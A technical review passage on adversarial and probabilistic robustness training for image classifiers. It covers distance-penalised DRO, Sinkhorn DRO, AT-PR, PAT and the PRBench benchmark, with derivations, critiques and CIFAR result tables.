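Such a function is strongly concave, so it has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly. At $\gamma = L$, for example, a suitable step size cuts the distance to the maximum by at least a third at every step, so at most about 0.2% of the distance remains after 15 steps.

The smoothness requirement rules out networks built from ReLUs, common units that output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, because the loss can have a kink where a unit's input crosses zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for ReLU networks is NP-hard, and they recommend ELUs, which replace the kink with an exponential curve.

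Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example $z_0$.
2. Starting from $z_0$, take gradient steps that increase $\ell(z) - \gamma\|z - z_0\|^2$. The experiments used 15.
3. Update the network by gradient descent on the ordinary loss at the point reached.

This is close to PGD training without the projection, but the maximum is unique, so Danskin's theorem applies and the last step uses the true gradient of the objective, up to the error left in the second step. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the other adversarial methods of the time.

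### Convergence and the certificate

Let $F$ be the penalised objective as a function of the parameters $\theta$, and let $\xi$ be the error allowed in the inner maximisation. After $T$ updates with a suitable step size,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\big\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8 L_\phi \Delta_F}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\kappa}\,\xi$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, $\Delta_F$ is the gap between the starting value of $F$ and its minimum, and $L_{\theta z}$ bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. The constant $L_\phi$ measures the smoothness of $F$ and contains a term in $1/\kappa$. The rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ is usual for non-convex training without an adversary, and so is the guarantee, which is a point with a small gradient but not necessarily a global minimum. Both terms of the bound grow without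 limit as $2\gamma$ falls towards $L$.

The second theorem bounds the worst-case loss on the population, not just on the $N$ training examples. With high probability, for every network, budget $B$ and price at once,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P, P_0) \le B} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma B + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_\gamma(z_i) + \epsilon_N$$

The first two terms follow from the definition of the penalised problem. If the adversary's distance is at most $B$, the penalty is at most $\gamma B$, and the expected loss minus the penalty can't exceed the average of $\phi_\gamma$. The last term accounts for the difference between the training sample and the population, and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

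The certificate is tightest when $B$ equals the average squared distance the adversary moved the inputs in training. For the two inputs in the table, that is $(0.25^2 + 0.75^2)/2 = 0.3125$. The bound on the increase in loss is then $2 \times 0.3125 + 0.625 = 1.25$, which equals the true worst case for that $B$. If $B$ is four times as large, the same penalty coefficient of 2 gives a bound of 3.125, while the true worst case is 2.5.

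In practice the weak part is $\epsilon_N$, which depends on the complexity of the whole class of networks. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. Without it, the bound still holds for a particular test set, and there it also covers a hard cap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \sup_{z:\,c(z, z_i) \le B} \ell(z) \;\le\; \gamma B + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\gamma(z_i)$$

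Unlike a PGD attack, this gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.693, so a bound of 0.2 means that an adversary with this cap can cause errors on at most 29% of the test inputs. These guarantees require the true maximum in $\phi_\gamma$. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed bound can be too low.

### The experiments of 2017

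The experiments were small, even for the time. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers and ELU activations. For the other methods, they capped perturbations at the root mean square distance that their own adversary had moved the inputs. Every method reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Under PGD attacks, the network trained with a distance penalty made fewer errors than those trained with a cap. This was also true for per-pixel attacks, although all the networks had been trained against Euclidean perturbations.

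The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so even at this distance penalty the proof did not cover every image. When the penalty was halved, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between methods became less clear. The network trained with the penalty did worse against large perturbations than networks trained with a per-pixel cap.

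They also tried the method on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright for 400 steps, with the adversary perturbing the system's state during training. When they doubled the pole's mass at test time, the ordinary controller lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 190 and 399. Both tests change the physics rather than attack each input, which suits the DRO objective well.

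### What the price leaves open

A distance penalty large enough to make the adversary's problem easy can also make the adversary harmless. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the steepest slope of a network is NP-hard to compute, and that known upper bounds reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The curvature bound $L$ is generally no easier to compute. If $L$ were also a million, the penalty would have to exceed 500,000, and the adversary would move an input with slope 10 by about 0.00001, so training would be almost the same as ordinary training. Useful penalties are far below this threshold, and below it neither the convergence theorem nor the computed certificate is reliable.

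A fixed penalty $\gamma$ also doesn't correspond to a fixed radius. For linear losses, the root mean square distance moved is the root mean square slope divided by $2\gamma$. If training halves every slope, the adversary moves half as far under the same penalty, so someone who wants robustness at a particular radius would have to keep lowering $\gamma$ as the network improves. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, that a fixed penalty may be optimal for some budget but is not guaranteed to be even close to optimal for a given one.

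They train against the budget itself. The budget covers the whole training set but each update uses a small batch, so their method estimates the root mean square slope of the loss from a random tenth of the data, gives each batch a share of the budget according to how steep the loss is on that batch, and runs a 20-step attack within that share. They used it to fine-tune five networks that were already robust to capped attacks on CIFAR-10. Robustness to the average-budget adversary improved while robustness to capped attacks stayed about the same. The gains were smaller for networks that had already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

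### Replacing the maximum with a soft maximum

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid the inner maximisation altogether. They add an entropy term with weight $\lambda$ to the transport cost, which makes it expensive to send all the mass from an input to a single point. At a fixed price, and apart from a constant, the loss at each input becomes

$$\gamma\lambda\,\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\Big[e^{\ell(z)/(\gamma\lambda)}\Big], \qquad Q(z) \propto e^{-c(z, z_0)/\lambda}$$

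This is the tilted loss with $t = 1/(\gamma\lambda)$. For squared distance and a uniform reference measure, $Q$ is Gaussian noise around the input with variance $\lambda/2$ in each coordinate. So this relaxation again uses a perturbation distribution, with a width set by $\lambda$. As $\lambda \to 0$, the expression approaches $\phi_\gamma$.

The soft maximum doesn't require a smooth loss or a large penalty on distance. It also makes the worst-case distribution continuous, whereas the ordinary Wasserstein adversary, given $N$ training examples, produces a distribution on at most $N+1$ points. Wang and colleagues consider a continuous worst case more plausible when the real distribution is continuous. For losses that are convex in the parameters, their algorithm needs nearly as few samples as ordinary training.

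For high-dimensional images, though, sampling has the same weakness as in tilting. With a linear loss, the soft maximum adds $a^2/(4\gamma)$ for every $\lambda$, the same as the true maximum. But at $a = 3$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, most of that value comes from perturbations around 0.75, which are more than ten standard deviations out, so random draws from $Q$ will almost never reach them. A larger $\lambda$ makes sampling easier but also makes the adversary more diffuse. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) uses iterative sampling to draw directly from the worst-case distribution, which also makes that distribution available for stress tests.

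### Prices and caps compared on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compare these methods at distance penalties too low for strong concavity. They also propose two improvements, based on the fact that under an ideal adversary, no two inputs could reduce the total transport cost by swapping destinations. Running gradient ascent separately on each input can violate this property. In their two-dimensional example, two ascents have a total squared distance of 36.6, and swapping their end points would reduce it to 28.0 without changing the total loss.

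The first method lets each input in a batch continue from another input's end point whenever that gives a higher loss minus the distance penalty. The second trains an additional network, whose architecture prevents wasteful swaps, to perturb all the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack used a Euclidean limit of 0.5, and the corruptions include noise, blur and weather effects.

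| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 0.20 | 81.92 | – |
| Hard cap | 90.05 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Price, separate ascents | 90.08 | 48.86 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00 | 49.61 | 79.41 | 6,241 |
| Price, shared end points | 91.39 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
| Price, perturbation network | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

Where its theorems don't apply, the method of Sinha and colleagues is slightly less robust than training with a hard cap, is no more accurate on clean images, and takes twice as long. Sinkhorn training gives about the same result as the hard cap but takes more than nine times as long.

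The two new methods do better on every measure except time, but it isn't clear that avoiding waste is the reason. Another entropic method in the same comparison wasted seven times as much transport cost as the separate ascents and still scored 1.5 points higher under AutoAttack. The version with shared end points also took 2.7 times as long as the separate ascents, so a more thorough search may explain part of its lead.

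## Using attacks to lower the failure share

CVaR training and PRASS sample perturbations at random, so they rarely hit the harmful ones. Ordinary adversarial training uses attacks to find harmful perturbations, but it searches for the single worst one, which may be very rare. Two recent methods also use attacks to choose their training points, but they are designed to lower the failure share instead of the maximum loss.

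### Training on the widest region of failures

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, proposes a different target for the inner search: the failing perturbation with the largest ball of failures around it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, turned this into a training method called AT-PR. For a failing perturbation $\delta$, let $k(\delta)$ be the largest radius such that the network misclassifies every point within that distance of $x+\delta$. The objective is

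$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^\star, y)\big], \qquad \delta^\star = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; k(\delta)$$

Correcting the network at the centre of a wide region is meant to correct much of the region too. In the running example, suppose the 14 perturbations with loss 2 lie close together and the one with loss 8 is on its own. PGD training targets the isolated one, and fixing it lowers the failure share from 1.5% to 1.4%. AT-PR targets the middle of the cluster, and if that fixes all 14, the failure share drops to 0.1%.

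Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so AT-PR approximates it:

1. Run PGD ten times on the image from random starting points. Each run has its own random step size and between 7 and 12 steps.
2. From each result that fools the network, search for the decision boundary, for at most 20 iterations. The distance to the boundary is the estimate of $k$.
3. Train on the result with the largest $k$.

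Ten runs can easily miss the widest region. If 5% of starting points lead to it, the chance that at least one of ten runs finds it is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The runs also take a lot of computation, around 95 gradients per image before the boundary search begins. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AT-PR took 160 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 30 seconds for PGD training.

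### Width and volume

The radius $k$ is a poor stand-in for the failure share in high dimensions. Suppose a network fails whenever the change to one particular pixel value falls in a band covering 5% of its allowed range. The failure share is 5%, but a ball of failures inside the band has a radius of at most 5% of the perturbation limit. Suppose the network also fails throughout a box half as wide as the perturbation set in every coordinate. The box has ten times the radius, so AT-PR would train on its centre. But the box contains only $2^{-3072}$ of the perturbations, and removing it would leave the failure share at 5%.

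Trained networks may not have failure regions shaped like these. If the decision boundary is roughly flat across the perturbation set, AT-PR adds little to PGD training, because both would choose the same point. The failing perturbation with the most room around it is then the one furthest beyond the boundary, which also has the highest loss. The two methods differ only when the boundary is curved enough to create separate failure regions and the widest region does not contain the perturbation with the highest loss.

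Zhang and colleagues report from experiments with 38 networks that AT-PR improves probabilistic robustness more than worst-case adversarial training does, that its effect varies less from input to input, and that it reduces generalisation less. They support the last claim with a theoretical bound that contains the total variation distance between the training perturbations and the random ones used in testing. This distance reaches its maximum of 1 when one distribution puts all its probability where the other puts none. PGD pushes many pixels exactly to the edge of the perturbation set, where continuous uniform noise lands with probability zero. The bound therefore exceeds 1 for both AT-PR and PGD training and can't distinguish them.

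*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reported smaller gains in a later rerun. Zhao and Khastgir had also worked on AT-PR. The rerun used AT-PR and PGD networks trained with two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under heavy random noise, AT-PR beat PGD training by 0.25 to 2.59 percentage points. Under lighter noise, the two were within 0.2 points of each other. AT-PR's clean accuracy was 0.6 to 1.8 points lower in all four cases, and its accuracy under attack was also lower. In the *PRBench* comparison, AT-PR's probabilistic robustness is also close to that of PGD training.

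### Sampling adversarial examples

Probabilistic Adversarial Training, or PAT, starts from two distributions over images. One of them favours images $x'$ near the original $x$, and the other favours images on which the network has a high loss:

$$p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x') \propto e^{-c_1\|x'-x\|^2}, \qquad p_{\mathrm{vic}}(x') = \frac{e^{c_2\,\ell(x')}}{Z}$$

Here $\ell(x')$ is the cross-entropy loss at $x'$ with the correct label of $x$, and $Z$ normalizes the second density. The normalized product of the two densities is the adversarial distribution $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$, which gives higher probability to images that are both close to the original and badly classified. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir reason that pushing the two distributions apart reduces their overlap and therefore the number of adversarial examples.

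They make this precise with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, here one minus the failure share $\varphi$ under noise drawn from $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$:

$$1 - \varphi \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\log Z - H(p_{\mathrm{dis}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{vic}})}{\gamma_*}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the noise, which doesn't depend on the network, and $\gamma_*$ is $c_2$ times the smallest loss a wrong answer can have. The method raises the bound by increasing $\mathrm{KL} - \log Z$.

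### The bound is Markov's inequality

Writing out the divergence shows what this amounts to. By definition,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{vic}}) = -H(p_{\mathrm{dis}}) + \log Z - c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{dis}}}[\ell]$$

Substituting this into the numerator cancels both the entropy and $\log Z$, and leaves $c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{dis}}}[\ell]$. The constant $c_2$ then cancels against the one in $\gamma_*$, so the theorem becomes

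$$\varphi \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{dis}}}[\ell]}{\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss of a wrong answer. This is Markov's inequality applied to the average loss under noise. An appendix to the paper states the same identity, without remarking that it makes the objective the perturbation-averaged risk, the one that ordinary noise training minimises.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir introduce $\gamma_*$ because they consider it hard to connect wrong answers to the cross-entropy loss. But $\ell_{\min}$ is at least 0.693 for every network, the same value used in the earlier bounds on the failure share. Using that value also avoids the concern that $\gamma_*$ might change during training. In the running example, it bounds the failure share at $0.1345/0.693$, or about 19%. The true share is 1.5%, and CVaR gives 5.8%.

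Because $Z$ cancels, the objective depends on the loss only where the noise lands, weighted by the noise distribution. This also undermines their description of $-\log Z$ as a global regulariser that discourages the network from moving its vulnerabilities elsewhere in the space of images.

Nor does a higher lower bound guarantee higher robustness, as they claim. Training can lower an average loss without fixing a single failure.

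### Weights that undo the sampling

In the theory, the gradient of this objective is estimated by drawing perturbed images from $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and weighting each one in proportion to $e^{-c_2\ell}$. This is importance sampling, in which weights correct for drawing from a distribution other than the target. Here they cancel the factor of $e^{c_2\ell}$ by which $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ favours high losses.

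The experiments use $c_2 = 0.42$. In the running example, sampling with this preference raises the chance of drawing the perturbation with loss 8 from 0.1% to about 2.6%, and the weights bring its influence back down to 0.1%. The convergence theorem for PAT shows that the estimate approaches the average gradient under $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ as the number of samples grows. If followed exactly, the method is therefore equivalent to noise training but takes much more computation.

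The algorithm departs from the theory because it draws only one perturbation for each image and normalises the weights across a batch of different images. The correct weights would then need an extra factor for each image, the average of $e^{c_2\ell}$ over its noise, which would take too much computation. Leaving that factor out while keeping $c_2 = 0.42$ would give an image with a loss of 10 only 1.5% of the weight of an image with no loss, so the hard images would have little effect on training. The algorithm therefore replaces $c_2$ in the weights with a much smaller $\beta = 0.001$.

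For each batch of 256 images, it does the following:

1. Replace every image with one of uniformly random pixels.
2. Repeat 100 times: add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel, then take a gradient step of size 0.3 that lowers $c_1\|x'-x\|^2 - c_2\,\ell(x')$, with $c_1 = 0.3$. Clip each entry of the gradient to between $-1$ and 1, and each pixel to its valid range.
3. Compute the loss $\ell_i$ at each end point and the weights

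$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\beta \ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta \ell_j}}$$

4. Update the network by gradient descent on $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, treating the weights as fixed.

At this $\beta$, a difference of 10 between two losses changes the ratio of their weights by about 1%, so the average is practically unweighted. This greatly weakens the explanation that PAT improves robustness by giving less weight to extreme adversarial examples.

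With the weights almost gone, nothing corrects the preference for high losses. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir work out that, if its samples come from $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$, the algorithm then optimises the tilted loss over perturbations with $t = c_2 - \beta = 0.419$, on data reweighted very slightly towards less vulnerable images. The failure-share bound still holds with the tilted loss in place of the average, but it is looser. In the running example, the tilted loss is about 0.20 and the bound rises from 19% to 29%.

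### From sampling to a distance penalty

However, the samples don't come from $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$. Step 2 is a form of Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps so that, after many steps, the positions follow a chosen distribution. For steps of 0.3, the noise should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.77$ per pixel, but the algorithm uses 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure behaves as if $c_1$ and $c_2$ were both 600,000 times larger, and the samples collect around peaks of $c_2\ell - c_1\|x'-x\|^2$.

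Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi solve the same inner problem of finding such a peak when they penalise the adversary for squared distance. Here the penalty coefficient is $c_1/c_2 \approx 0.71$. PAT trains on their penalised attack, except for the clipping, the random start, a little noise and the number of steps, which is 100 instead of 15. As in their method, a small penalty coefficient leaves many separate peaks, so where an attack ends can depend on where it started.

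The tests use far milder noise than $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$, but using the full amount would not make the theory useful at these settings. With $c_1 = 0.3$, the density of $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ drops by only 26% when a pixel moves from black to white, so images drawn from it are close to static, with a faint trace of the original.

### Results

The table gives results from Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir on CIFAR-100, in per cent. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last two columns give the average share of random perturbations that leave the answer correct, at noise scales of 0.1 and 0.2 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). These shares are estimated from 100 perturbations per image. WRN-50-2 is a wider and deeper network than ResNet-18.

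| Network | Training | Clean | PGD attack | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 54.50 | 22.48 | 89.27 | 46.90 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 53.56 | 26.74 | 89.07 | 56.24 |
| ResNet-18 | AT-PR | 52.67 | 21.48 | 89.09 | 47.64 |
| ResNet-18 | PAT without weights | 53.21 | 16.84 | 90.47 | 59.83 |
| ResNet-18 | PAT | 53.54 | 17.50 | 90.77 | 59.78 |
| WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55 | 24.04 | 92.06 | 58.99 |
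| WRN-50-2 | MART | 42.61 | 24.67 | 92.03 | 66.51 |
| WRN-50-2 | AT-PR | 48.47 | 22.02 | 92.11 | 61.58 |
| WRN-50-2 | PAT without weights | 50.17 | 16.92 | 91.65 | 63.98 |
| WRN-50-2 | PAT | 49.95 | 17.26 | 92.28 | 67.12 |

PAT has higher probabilistic robustness than every earlier method in the comparison, at every noise scale and on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At scale 0.2, it leads ordinary PGD training on WRN-50-2 by 8.13 points, and it leads the best earlier method in each of the four cases by 0.26 to 3.54 points. At scale 0.1, its lead over the best earlier method is at most 0.32 points. Two variants that the researchers built to test the weights sometimes do better than PAT on CIFAR-100. PAT without weights is 0.05 points ahead for ResNet-18 at scale 0.2, and PGD training with weights is ahead for WRN-50-2 at scale 0.1, with 92.66%.

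PAT's drawback is lower accuracy under attack than PGD training, by 5 to 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 13 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is still about 32%, whereas that of noise-trained networks is close to zero. This is further evidence that the algorithm isn't minimising the average loss in its theory. Training takes about seven minutes per pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, or nearly twelve hours for the full 100 passes.

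### What explains the gains

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit the weights with part of the improvement. On WRN-50-2, removing the weights lowers robustness at scale 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98%. On ResNet-18, removing them barely changes it (59.83% without, 59.78% with). A reweighting of around 1% is unlikely to cause a three-point difference, and ordinary variation between training runs is a likelier explanation. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report no repeated runs or error bars, so the size of that variation is unknown.

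Their other tests of the weights suggest that it can be very large. When they added the weights to training with a single-step attack, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.00% to 42.63% for WRN-50-2 but stayed near zero for ResNet-18. Single-step training is prone to overfitting to its own attack, so if they used the same $\beta$ here, the most plausible explanation is that one run happened to collapse and the other didn't.

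The attack itself is a more likely explanation for the gain. On CIFAR-100, replacing PGD with PAT's attack, without any weights, raises robustness at noise scale 0.2 by 12.9 points for ResNet-18 and 5.0 points for WRN-50-2. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 gains 2.8 points and WRN-50-2 loses 0.7. PGD training changed each pixel by at most 8/255, while a noise scale of 0.2 corresponds to 51/255. PAT penalises Euclidean distance but has no cap, so it can make larger changes to individual pixels. The comparison doesn't include PGD training with a larger cap or a plain distance penalty, which would show how much of the gain comes from these larger changes.

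Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also don't say whether their robustness figures include images that the network misclassifies without noise. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 trained with PAT has a clean accuracy of 82.44% and a probabilistic robustness of 95.53% at scale 0.1. Noise rarely corrects enough mistakes to explain that gap, so the robustness figure almost certainly excludes the misclassified images, as *PRBench* does explicitly.

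A network can then score well by being reliable on a smaller set of easy images. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often the network is right on noisy versions of all the test images. For WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100 at scale 0.2, this estimate is 33.5% for PAT, 29.2% for PGD training and 28.3% for MART. PAT remains the best method in all four cases at this scale. At scale 0.1, it falls behind clean logit pairing in all four. Clean logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

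The theory behind PAT leads to noise training, but the experiments don't include a noise-trained network, which would be the most informative comparison. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at scale 0.1, the same multiplication gives about 79% for PAT. The network that Wang, Webb and Rainforth trained on uniform noise of up to 25/255, which is nearly the same scale, classified 89.9% of noisy test images correctly. That network had a different architecture, and the noise in the PAT tests may be Gaussian and therefore harsher. But it needed only one random perturbation per image, while PAT needs 100 gradient steps.

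## The objectives measured on the same models

The results so far come from separate papers that used different networks, noise and tuning, and they conflict. Robey and colleagues found that CVaR training did much better than noise training on CIFAR-10, but when the PRASS researchers reran it, it did no better than ordinary training. *PRBench*, the source of AT-PR's training time above, trains networks with several of these objectives under one procedure. It covers 229 networks, seven image sets, 13 training methods and ten architectures, from a four-layer network to a large vision transformer. It reports each network's clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, probabilistic robustness, gap between training and test results, and training time. A public leaderboard lists the networks.

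Five of the eight authors also worked on AT-PR, and one of those five worked on PRASS as well. The results don't particularly favour either method.

About half of the 13 methods are variants of adversarial training, so the selection is narrower than it looks. The relaxations are noise training (with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise), CVaR and AT-PR. The selection includes no power means, tilted losses or distance penalties. Zhang and colleagues group EVaR with CVaR as conceptually similar and report no separate results for it.

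KL-PGD, the one new adversarial method, searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the output on the clean image. It then trains the network on the perturbed image with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Zhang and colleagues added it as a diagnostic, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the training loss.

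The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All values are percentages except the time in the last column, which is in seconds per pass through the training images. Training perturbations were at most 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the PGD attack has 20 steps. The two noise columns give the average share of uniform random perturbations that leave the answer correct, at radii of 0.03 and 0.12. These columns and ProbAcc count only images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation.

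| Training | Clean | PGD attack | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.12 | ProbAcc(0.01) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 89.82 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 94.90 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 33.45 | 0.00 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 92.56 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 46.53 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 98.24 | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 49.46 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 98.01 | 30 |
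| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 48.43 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 98.14 | 27 |

KL-PGD matches or beats AT-PR on clean accuracy and under both attacks, comes within a point of it on noise, and takes about a sixth of the time.

In this table, CVaR training beats plain noise training only under the PGD attack. Both score zero under AutoAttack, and CVaR does worse on every other measure. These results probably reflect one setting of CVaR rather than the objective itself. The CVaR network of Robey and colleagues had higher clean accuracy and almost no resistance to PGD, and a larger tolerance level $\rho$ would tend to produce that difference. Zhang and colleagues list the number of samples they used for CVaR, 20, but not the tolerance level.

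### What the training time buys

CVaR training takes twice as long as PGD training in *PRBench*, although Robey and colleagues claim that it takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. The ratio is similar on WRN-28-10, a larger network, where a pass takes 313 seconds for CVaR, 165 for PGD and 15 for noise.

These times are roughly proportional to the number of gradient computations. Noise training computes one gradient per image and takes 3 seconds. Ten-step PGD computes ten for the attack and one for the update, and takes 30 seconds. CVaR training takes about 20 times as long as noise training, as expected if it computes one gradient for each of its 20 perturbations.

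The 2022 claim might still hold for a better implementation. Evaluating a network takes roughly a third as much computation as evaluating it and computing gradients. A program could evaluate all 20 perturbations first and then compute gradients only for those above the threshold, often just one. This would take as much computation as about eight evaluations with gradients per image, slightly less than PGD. Using fewer perturbations would also save time but would somewhat reduce robustness.

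AT-PR's 160 seconds is, if anything, low, because Zhang and colleagues used five PGD candidates per image, half as many as in the original method.

### Robustness that disappears under a different attack

The CVaR-trained network has 33.45% accuracy under PGD but 0% under AutoAttack. A gap this large means the PGD figure mostly reflects that attack's failure to find adversarial examples. For the PGD-trained network, accuracy under the two attacks differs by only about three percentage points.

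Even before AutoAttack, there were signs that PGD overestimated the CVaR network's robustness. Going from ten PGD steps to 20 lowered its accuracy from 41.79% to 33.45%, so the search had not finished after ten. The same change lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.4 points. The benchmark also includes the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients for 20 steps too but uses a loss based on the margin between the scores of the wrong and right classes. This attack reduced the CVaR network's accuracy to zero. Gradients were therefore enough to find the errors, and PGD missed them because it followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

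This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network becomes harder to attack by a particular gradient method without becoming more robust. CVaR training scored 15.71% under PGD on WRN-28-10 and 34.88% on VGG-19, an older architecture, but almost nothing under AutoAttack on either, so the effect isn't limited to one network. Zhang and colleagues report the gap but don't explain it, and its cause isn't clear.

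For the other relaxations, a result under PGD alone is therefore somewhat suspect, including the 4% to 5% that PRASS networks kept. PAT did nearly as well under at least one other attack. On CIFAR-10, its ResNet-18 kept 32.53% accuracy under PGD and 30.51% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, according to Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir.

### Probabilistic robustness "for free"

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free". On the ResNet-18, each of their six adversarial methods classifies over 99% of random perturbations correctly at the training radius, and over 97% of the correctly classified images meet the 1% tolerance. At larger radii, the networks trained with noise or CVaR deteriorate much faster than the adversarially trained ones. Neither noise nor CVaR training gave any adversarial robustness under AutoAttack.

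They go on to propose what they call a "bold hypothesis", that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. They count AT-PR as support, because the one such method that competes with adversarial training is itself built on attacks. An earlier version of the benchmark was apparently more tentative, to judge by the title under which *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) cites it: *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*

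PGD training lowers clean accuracy by ten points compared with noise training and takes ten times as long. These are added drawbacks for anyone who doesn't already want protection against an attacker.

The benchmark also combines its measures into a single score, and adversarial training usually ranks highest there too. To compute the score, the benchmark rescales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the results. With equal weights, a small spread between methods counts as much as a large one. On the ResNet-18, for example, ProbAcc(0.05) ranges from 93.48% to 98.82%, and accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 54%. Zhang and colleagues also vary the weights, and note that a consumer product and a safety-critical system may need different ones.

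### Which images count

The case for adversarial training depends heavily on scoring only images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation. Under this scoring, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" would have 10% accuracy but 100% probabilistic robustness, because no perturbation would change its output.

Zhang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that being "robustly wrong", or giving the same wrong answer for an image even under noise, is not a strength in a network. They cite other researchers who write that for a wrongly classified sample, "the robustness should be 0". They found that the code published with the CVaR method includes misclassified images when it computes ProbAcc, which they treated as a possible inconsistency and corrected.

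That quotation supports the opposite choice. Giving a misclassified image a robustness of zero keeps it in the average as a failure, whereas Zhang and colleagues drop it from the average. Robey and colleagues compare every perturbed answer with the true label, not with the network's original answer, so an image that the network always gets wrong already counts as a failure. The worry about robustly wrong images therefore doesn't apply to their score. Consistent with this, their PGD-trained network had a ProbAcc(0.1) of 83.18%, just below its clean accuracy of 84.38%. The score would have been far higher if robustly wrong images had counted as successes.

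A reasonable case for the narrower denominator is that it separates the effect of noise from mistakes that the network makes anyway, and anyone who wants the combined figure can look up clean accuracy in the next column. But methods whose clean accuracies differ by ten points are hard to compare, because each method's score is computed on a different set of images. The benchmark is also inconsistent, since its accuracy under attack counts every test image.

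Multiplying the published scores by clean accuracy, as for PAT, counts the images that those scores leave out as failures. For ProbAcc(0.01), the product is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both without perturbation and under at least 99% of perturbations. This equals one minus the modified risk that Bungert and colleagues proposed. The next table gives the products for the same six networks, in per cent. They are calculated from the benchmark's figures but do not appear in it.

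| Training | ProbAcc(0.01), radius 0.03 | Noise, 0.08 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 89.4 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| CVaR | 83.2 | 78.9 | 61.4 |
| AT-PR | 84.8 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| PGD | 82.2 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 85.9 | 85.7 | 82.9 |

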